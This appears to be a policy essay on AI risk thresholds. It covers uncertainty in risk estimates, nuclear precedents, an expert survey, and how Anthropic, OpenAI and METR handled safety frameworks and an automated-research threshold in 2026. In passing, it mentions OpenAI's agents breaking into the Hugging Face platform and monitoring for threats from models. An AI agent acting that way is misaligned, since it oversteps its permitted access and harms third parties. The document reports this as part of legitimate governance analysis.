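Errors in the inputs multiply. If six independent inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could plausibly be wrong by a factor of about 15. If all six errors were in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 729.

Righetti's central estimates imply that AI adds about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic before any safeguards. Suppose a developer's safeguards block 99.5% of the added risk, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, as in the earlier worked example. The decision then depends on the share of capable people who would try to make a virus in a given year, which nobody can measure well.

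| Share who would try | Added risk before safeguards | Added risk after safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Righetti's estimate | 0.085% | 4 in 1,000,000 | Release |
| Righetti's estimate | 0.85% | 4 in 100,000 | Release |
| Ten times his estimate | 8.5% | 4 in 10,000 | Do not release |

The past can't show which row is right. Even under the highest figure, which puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic without AI at about 1.5%, there would be a 64% chance of seeing none in 30 years. Intelligence agencies may know more about how many people want to cause an epidemic, but they probably could not show a developer most of their evidence.

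### Using estimates this uncertain

Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not yet determine them, which leaves companies a good deal of discretion. If a risk estimate suggested that a capability threshold was too lax, a company could leave the threshold alone because it had good reasons to distrust the estimate. In the meantime, Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to gain practice and collect data on near misses. Later work mostly supports their caution. Ziosi and colleagues say that AI risk modelling is still at an early stage and warn that a single score can give a false sense of precision.

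The weakness of this position is that a company can distrust every estimate it dislikes. Some researchers therefore want numerical limits despite the uncertainty. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are approaching one. It proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain quantities so that new evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. Murray and colleagues used the same technique.

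People who put the burden of proof on developers treat wide uncertainty as a reason for a larger safety margin or for no release at all. One way to add a margin is to compare the limit with the top of the estimated range, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes as deliberate overestimation. Using the bottom of the range instead would spare companies unnecessary rules. In Righetti's scenario with AI, the top is 13% and the bottom is 0.15%, so a regulator and a developer could accept the same risk model and still report risks that differ by a factor of more than 80.

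In his scenario, the top of the range is 13 times the central estimate. Safeguards would need to block 98.8% of the added risk to bring the central estimate under a limit of 1 in 10,000, and about 99.9% to bring the top of the range under it. To be 95% confident of the higher figure, testers would have to see about 3,000 independent, realistic attempts without one success. Developers could not stage 3,000 attempts that each take months, so they would have to rely on shorter tests and argue that these resemble real attempts. For a dangerous enough model, requiring a large safety margin may amount to a ban until the tests improve.

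Using the top of the range seems too strict for a model that a company can withdraw, if the harm is likely to build up slowly enough for somebody to notice. The case for using it is much stronger if the developer intends to publish the model's weights.

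## How much risk is acceptable, and who may decide

Suppose everyone agreed that a model would add 1 in 20,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, or an expected 50 additional deaths a year. One person might accept this for a tool that speeds up cancer research, and another might refuse because nobody asked the people who could die. More testing wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

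Better measurement can narrow such a disagreement by showing what a further safeguard would cost or how much benefit the research brings. Somebody still has to choose the acceptable level of risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that this choice is often left to AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because readers had to infer the tolerance from the framework's descriptions of dangerous capabilities.

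### Harms, costs, uncertainty and fairness

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in setting any risk threshold: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these.

Larger benefits can justify a looser limit. Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators have tried to calculate how much looser. They took aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, calculated how much benefit society got for each death, and applied the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would work badly for AI because an entertainment chatbot with 100 million subscribers would be allowed many more deaths than a little-used model that helped design a vaccine.

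Some harms and benefits also cannot be measured in a common unit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model, or whether a large improvement elsewhere can make up for it. For example, a model might prevent far more cybercrime than it causes but still give some help to bioterrorists.

A regulator can loosen the risk limit when safeguards are expensive, unless it thinks some risks are too high to accept, however expensive they are to reduce. In that case, it can set two thresholds, as British nuclear regulators do, and consider cost only when the risk is below the upper one.

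Uncertainty forces a choice between two mistakes, blocking a safe model and releasing a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues would have a larger safety margin the more serious and irreversible the harm. Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than the number of deaths alone would justify. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, the Dutch nuclear limit is a yearly probability of

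10⁻⁵ ÷ *N*²

which is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in a billion for a thousand. The accident is a hundred times deadlier but has to be ten thousand times rarer, so each expected death in it counts a hundred times as much. No experiment could show that a hundred is the right number.

Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. A model might save 1,000 lives a year, mostly among patients in rich countries, and cause 100 expected deaths a year, mostly in places with weak hospitals and few subscribers. Lives saved would outnumber deaths ten to one, which favours release, but the people most at risk might reasonably object. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds lean towards adding up everyone's welfare, though a regulator can account for fairness, for instance by separately capping the risk to any one group.

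Most regulators have avoided these questions by copying a number from another industry or country. That works tolerably for the risk to one person, where many have settled on 1 in a million a year. It works much less well for disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for certain Swiss installations and tunnels. An AI regulator that copied an existing threshold would have to choose among values that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

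Other regulators have looked at the risks that people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence of which risks they would let a software company impose on them. The remaining method is cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need it because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits, but Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that nobody can price.

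### Absolute and marginal risk

A limit can apply to the total risk from AI or to the marginal risk, which is the risk that one more model adds. Most developers prefer to use marginal risk, but they measure it against different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models.

The baseline for measuring added risk can matter more than the limit. Suppose no release may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and each of ten successive models adds 2 in 100,000 to the risk from the models before it. Each model meets the limit when compared with its predecessors, but together the ten add 2 in 10,000, twice the limit.

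| Release | Added to earlier models | Total added by AI | Judged against earlier models | Judged against a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | Passes | Passes |
| 5th | 2 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | Passes | Just passes |
| 6th | 2 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 | Passes | Fails |
| 10th | 2 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 | Passes | Fails |

Even if each release uses only a fifth of its risk allowance, together they can reach twice the limit. Ziosi and colleagues, citing work by Alaga and Chen, call this a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that comparing each new model with existing ones could let the overall risk grow exponentially, because more models come out every year.

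Measuring risk against a fixed baseline favours whoever releases first. If five models together use up the acceptable risk, the sixth developer has to stop even though its model adds no more risk than the first one did, unless the regulator makes the earlier five tighten their safeguards to leave room. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a fixed baseline, comparing the harm with a world "without generative AI", according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no comparison. A baseline without AI also gets harder to estimate as time passes. Loss of control has no such baseline, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out, so the whole risk is new.

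The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that refusing it achieves little if an equal one is already available. If a new model is nearly a copy of an existing one, a terrorist who can't get the new model will use the existing one, and the public will lose a cheaper or more convenient product. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for models with published weights. It would require the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. European transport regulators have a similar principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

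The transport comparison offers less reassurance about open-weight models, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new open-weight model adds to those already available. An open model is also not equivalent to a closed model with the same abilities. A company can withdraw the closed model, but doing so no longer helps once a matching open model is out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* therefore rejects justifying each open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

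The strength of the argument also depends on who makes it. A company cannot remove its rivals' models from the market, so it can reasonably consider the marginal effect of its own release. A government may be able to restrict all comparable models at once, and it would miss that option if it assessed them one by one. It probably needs a limit on total risk as well as one for each release. But the government is in much the same position as the company when anyone can download the weights of a foreign model.

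### How American nuclear regulators chose a number

In 1954 the US Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear accidents and left the regulator to define it. For two decades officials approved plants without stating how much risk they were accepting. They could hardly have stated it, because no method for estimating a power reactor's risk existed until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

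After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety philosophy better, and the agency's expert advisory committee drafted a trial set of limits by October 1980. For comparison, the committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2.

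Two proposals came from industry. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to a person's yearly risk of death. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, about the risk people accept in everyday life. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published a draft for comment in 1982. It issued a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983 and adopted the final policy in 1986, seven years after the accident.

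The NRC first stated its goals in words. In the 1983 version, nobody should bear a "significant additional risk" from a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC then set the threshold for "significant" at 0.1%. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For the population within 50 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If ordinary accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first limit would be 1 in 2 million a year.

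The 0.1% figure was a judgement, and 1% would have been just as easy to calculate. The NRC also never made the goals binding. Travers (2001) explains in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy still influenced regulatory decisions, mainly through the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants needed improvements. In 1982 the commissioners wanted the numbers to support professional judgement without replacing it. This is close to how Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds for AI.

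### What carries over to AI

Legislators at first asked for nuclear safety without defining it, and those in charge accepted an unstated risk until an accident embarrassed them. The nuclear debate also suggests a way around the problem of the ten releases. The Atomic Industrial Forum started from the whole expected fleet and wanted an accident like Three Mile Island to happen only about once in several decades, so it proposed limiting serious core damage to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 200 reactors would have one such accident every 50 years on average. An AI regulator could similarly start with the total risk it would accept from all the models it expected on the market, and divide that among them.

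The comparison is much weaker for misuse. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. AI thresholds mostly address attacks by terrorists and criminals, so the best-known example of a society choosing a number for acceptable risk omits the hardest part of the problem.

How far a risk spreads also matters, because the same limit on individual risk allows more deaths when more people are exposed. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, an annual limit of 1 in 2 million for each of them allows one expected death in 2,000 years. If a model exposes all 8 billion people to the same individual risk, the limit allows 4,000 expected deaths every year.

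It is also unclear what to compare AI with, since it has no equivalent of coal. In the 2025 survey of biosecurity experts, the median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, without the AI capability in question, was 0.3%. If AI could add only 0.1% of that, the limit would be

0.003 × 0.001 = 0.000003

or 3 in a million a year. If AI could instead add 0.1% of the world's accidental deaths, the 4,000 expected deaths would permit a 4% yearly chance of the same epidemic. Both calculations copy the nuclear rule faithfully, and their results differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

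### What experts and the public think

The fullest evidence on who should decide comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts, most of them members of the OECD's network of AI experts from government, business, universities and civil society. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements were grouped under 13 questions about what thresholds should look like, who should set and verify them, and what should happen when a model exceeds one.

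| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The fourth row is striking because it is fairly close to current practice and to how some developers defend their frameworks. Panels are popular, but that leaves open who makes the final decision when members disagree, as companies and civil society groups presumably would.

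The experts were lukewarm about every method of setting a risk threshold, rating expert opinion 0.63, thresholds from other industries 0.61, cost-benefit analysis 0.59, and the risks people accept in everyday life −0.02. The average rating was zero for whether exceeding a threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because respondents distrusted current risk estimates. They agreed much more on having a ceiling for unacceptable risk (1.25), and on requiring further safeguards below it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90).

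Private-sector respondents leaned against separate thresholds for open models (−0.42, compared with 0.52 for everyone else). They were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33). They made up only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

A public consultation on the OECD's website asked six open questions and had 45 participants, three of whom had also taken the expert survey. Twelve emphasised expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight emphasised consulting the public. One objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." People who volunteer for an online consultation like this are not typical of the public, and Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. They also didn't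 ask the experts directly whether thresholds were a good idea. Both the survey and the consultation took place well before the incidents of 2026.

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of the public on how much AI risk it would accept. Pollsters have asked how worried people are and how likely they think human extinction is, but a person can think a disaster unlikely and still find the chance unacceptable. Answers about acceptable risk might also depend heavily on how the question is worded. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds smaller than a risk of 1 in 100 over a century, though the two are about the same.

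### Who could set the threshold

No single body combines a mandate from the public with technical knowledge, speed and independence. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Possible setter | Mandate | Knowledge | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strong, since voters can remove its members | Usually limited | Slow | Exposed to lobbying and party politics |
| Regulator | Delegated by the legislature | Good, if it can hire specialists and see the evidence | Moderate | Depends on its funding and appointments |
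| Standards body | Weak | Strong on methods | Slow | Weak if companies supply most of the experts |
| Expert panel | Advisory | Strong | Fast | Limited, because many specialists have ties to developers |
| Citizens' assembly | Represents the public, but nobody elected it | Depends on briefings | Fairly fast once it meets | Strong, if the briefings are fair |
| International body | Comes from governments, far from voters | Can draw on many countries | Slow | Free of any one company, but powerful members may block it |

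The NRC's goals came from several of these. Congress supplied the mandate, an expert committee wrote a first draft in about a year and a half, and the regulator consulted people and took responsibility for the result. The weakness was that Congress never said how safe was safe enough. A legislature that felt unable to choose a number for AI could still decide whether cost may ever excuse exceeding the limit, and whether the limit applies to each model or to all models combined.

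A citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and deliberate, could advise on those questions. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' study gave public input a rating of 0.66, the lowest of any group they considered, and some worried that the public lacks technical knowledge. That concern is a good reason not to ask an assembly how likely an attack is, but virologists have no special insight into whether a death in a large disaster should count a hundred times as much as a death in a small one.

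Standards bodies are better suited to deciding how to measure risk than how much to accept. Ziosi and colleagues describe one standard technique, "risk bearing capacity", which estimates how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A company could stay within that limit and still impose an intolerable risk on everyone else.

International bodies have mostly left risk thresholds to national governments. Behrens and Özcan report that many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards are not binding and leave specific thresholds to each country. They also report that France's limit on the risk of reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. The French can tolerate that difference more easily because most reactors are far from their border. With AI, people everywhere would be exposed to whatever risk the most permissive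 country with a leading developer allowed.

Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum standard, measured in the same way for every company, that any company could exceed. They derived a workable threshold for automated AI research, based on the observed rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, and it already covers the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use. For cyberattacks they managed only an illustrative calculation, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. Even the existing harm from cybercrime is hard to agree on. One estimate puts the worldwide damage at $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If countries adopted the nuclear rule of 0.1%, AI could add $500 million of damage a year by the first figure and less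 than $17 million by the second. An international body might do best to agree on how to measure harm before it tries to set a limit.

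## Do safety frameworks hold developers to their thresholds?

Critics of safety frameworks complain that the wording is vague, that companies can change it, and that each company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check these complaints. Much of it concerns Anthropic, probably because Anthropic publishes more about its own decisions than most of its rivals.

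### How specific the thresholds are

The most detailed check of the frameworks' wording comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The paper also calculates what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any developer on every criterion.

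| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 51% |

No developer scored 25% or more for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Developers tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could measure. Most also scored close to zero for plans to look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. For big decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider", and it was often unclear who made the final decision.

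Developers often reply that the science is too young for anything more precise. The scores support this argument for risk analysis, where even the industry's best practices add up to only 28%, but not for governance. Appointing an auditor requires no scientific advance, and a company could score 75% on governance by copying arrangements that other developers already have. Yet only Anthropic documented a post resembling a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors.

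These scores should be discounted somewhat. Companies are scored against the framework that Campos and colleagues proposed, and Campos is also one of the raters, so a company loses marks partly for disagreeing with SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues concede that scoring is subjective and that they judged what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also think low marks may be natural in a field this new. Still, they seem right to conclude that current frameworks work better as a company's internal tool than as something outsiders can hold it to, because it's hard to show that a company has broken a promise to "consider" something.

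The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, compared companies' 2025 frameworks with the EU code's requirement for clear and measurable thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly described dangerous capabilities in words, without explaining how they had chosen them. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for biological and similar weapons, and shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations. The institute found no public framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

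xAI did give numbers. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But the company didn't connect either figure to a particular threat or to particular safeguards. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed, and nothing in the framework explained why that level was safe. A number is only useful here if somebody has worked out what harm it corresponds to.

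Developers have good reasons to be vague about their tests. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and Meta withholds the details of its threat scenarios for security reasons. But neither reason explains why a company can't state the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept.

The law may encourage developers to write vague frameworks. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to leave out precise commitments, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

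### What happened to Anthropic's promise to stop

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Since February 2026 its promises to delay a model have depended on its rivals. If its safeguards aren't ready, its managers now usually decide what to do at the time, rather than following a promise made in advance.

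That rewrite was the largest in a series of changes, some of which made the policy stricter.

| Date | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that advances AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed tests or fixed safety buffer |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
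| May 2025 | None | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and a public safety roadmap | No unconditional promise to hold a model back |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | None |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff |

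Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are good. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025 because it thought the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and because few employees could steal one. That is plausible, but the timing was awkward because the company first applied the standard about a week later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

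The October 2024 changes followed a review in which Anthropic found it had fallen short of its own policy in several small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for. The company judged that none of this had added much risk. Anthropic deserves credit for doing the review and publishing the results, but no one else was in a position to check, and it dealt with the late tests and the missing buffer partly by relaxing the policy.

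Anthropic can fairly answer that it never claimed the policy was permanent. In the first version, it called the policy a framework that would "evolve over time", and in later versions it warned that it might revise key commitments if rivals made no similar ones. It also keeps a public log of changes. Stelling and colleagues complain that outsiders often can't tell a sensible update from a weaker promise because companies don't publish such a log.

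*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defends the rewrite on the grounds that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI likes the new reports and roadmaps, though these still rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

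GovAI is probably right about honesty, because a government that relied on a company's promise to stop and then saw it broken would be worse off than one that knew there was no such promise. But Anthropic's reversal is a strong argument for outside rules. The company kept its unconditional commitment for less than two and a half years, and dropped it once it thought it might well have to stop while others went ahead.

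The roadmap that came with the new policy has a similar status. Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself against them. It also says it will try not to lower goals merely because it failed to reach them.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a developer take fewer precautions when its competitors do. OpenAI's is the most explicit, allowing the company to relax its requirements after a rival's unsafe release. Meta's 2025 framework was less obvious. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and would withhold one that gave significant help without being unique. Once a rival's model could do the same damage, Meta could presumably argue that its own was no longer unique and keep developing it.

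Anthropic's clauses work differently because they add duties when rivals are careful. But its promise to delay until it matches their precautions applies only if all of them are careful. Suppose five companies have highly capable models, and four can make a convincing safety case. Because the fifth can't, Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more costly to adopt, but it doesn't have to delay a model while it catches up.

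The companies justify these clauses by arguing that stopping alone would be dangerous, and Anthropic has tried to make that argument harder to abuse. If it goes ahead despite a high overall risk, partly on the grounds that other companies create much of the danger anyway, it has to publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. These disclosures would give a legislature useful evidence that a race was under way, but they wouldn't slow it. Stelling and colleagues worry that standards could fall across the industry if companies keep measuring themselves against one another.

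### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Self-assessment is usually hard to check because outsiders don't have the evidence. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a partial exception, since the evaluator METR has seen much of the evidence behind it.

The threshold was already causing difficulty in the first half of 2026. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but thought the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it hadn't seen later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

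The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, the level set in the policy. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

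That is 1.5% short of the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 1.5%. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores, made a few months later, was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. "Less than two" and "about two" were therefore both fair descriptions of the August evidence, but "less than two" suggested that Anthropic was still some way below the threshold. METR thought "about two" would have been more informative.

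METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. METR found that Anthropic had presented a close call to the public as clearer than it was, but did not find that the company had made a false statement.

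METR published a broader study on the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though METR didn't test the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They also concluded that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the increase. The policy uses a somewhat different baseline, progress without much help from AI, so this finding didn't settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought it had. She works at METR but was giving a personal view and hadn't seen the unredacted study.

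At the same time, Anthropic was changing its account in the documents it filed to sell shares. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

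The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Acting on expectations is sensible, and fairly precautionary, because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. But forecasts are harder to check than results. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

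### What followed from meeting it

Anthropic's policy didn't require it to stop anything when it crossed the threshold. The policy says the company will then carry out ambitious research on security, log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or models, and examine Claude's behaviour systematically. Its own testers should become better at finding ways round its filters than all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined. It must report on all this and let at least one outside expert review the report. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, long before it crossed the threshold.

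Anthropic recommends far more at this threshold for the industry as a whole. It says developers should make a strong argument that their models would not make a state-backed team or a malicious insider significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The internal controls would probably have to bind even the chief executive. If Anthropic had promised to meet that standard before going further, the November determination would have had nearly the same consequences as a precautionary rule. Instead, the company told investors that it was "evaluating the implications".

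The promises to delay depend on rivals and cover only models that have crossed the threshold or are about to. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has such a model. Twenty days later, Amodei announced a training delay and a release pause, which he presented as voluntary.

### What outsiders and staff can check

METR was able to publish its main conclusions in November, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

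The explanation is reasonable here, because a cautious company shouldn't publish a recipe for faster AI research. Withholding it also means that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier and lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let the company veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

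A company can also miss its own failures. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and that it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result, though only to "low". The disclosure counts in favour of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but during those eleven months, anyone who checked the company's promises against its own public account would have got the wrong answer.

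Because outsiders see so little, employees may be the only people able to notice a broken commitment. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said, without elaborating, that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

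The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. He added that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

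The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both sides may be describing the same events, if the researchers shared something they thought an evaluator needed but managers thought was secret. Either way, OpenAI decided what was sensitive, investigated the matter and imposed the penalty. The three researchers feared that how the company communicated about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, OpenAI has weakened one of the few checks on how its leaders apply their own framework.

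Under Anthropic's policy, employees can report breaches anonymously and can choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive the report. The company also promises to protect them from retaliation. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it doesn't judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### Cases where a threshold changed a decision

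Frameworks have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which is how a framework is supposed to work. Anthropic showed similar caution in its extra risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, as did OpenAI in its August announcement about Astra. Anthropic's release pause in November was a clearer case of restraint, but the company's written thresholds almost certainly didn't require it.

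Mowshowitz's view of frameworks in *Anthropic Risk Report* fits this record fairly well. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. If a model stays under the threshold but is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to catch, he expects the company to act as though the model had crossed it. He takes the documents seriously but no longer literally. He would still like companies to honour a threshold when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count.

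On this reading, frameworks mostly organise the judgement of people who already want to be careful, and do much less to restrain a management that has decided to go ahead. They lead a company to test for particular dangers and prepare safeguards early, and they leave a written record that a group like METR can check. Without the factor of two in Anthropic's policy, METR would have had nothing definite to compare with the company's data.

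### How far a framework can replace a precautionary requirement

A regulator with a precautionary requirement would still need most of a good framework, including the tests, the safeguards matched to capabilities and the regular reports. Developers have already done a lot of that work, and starting again would be wasteful.

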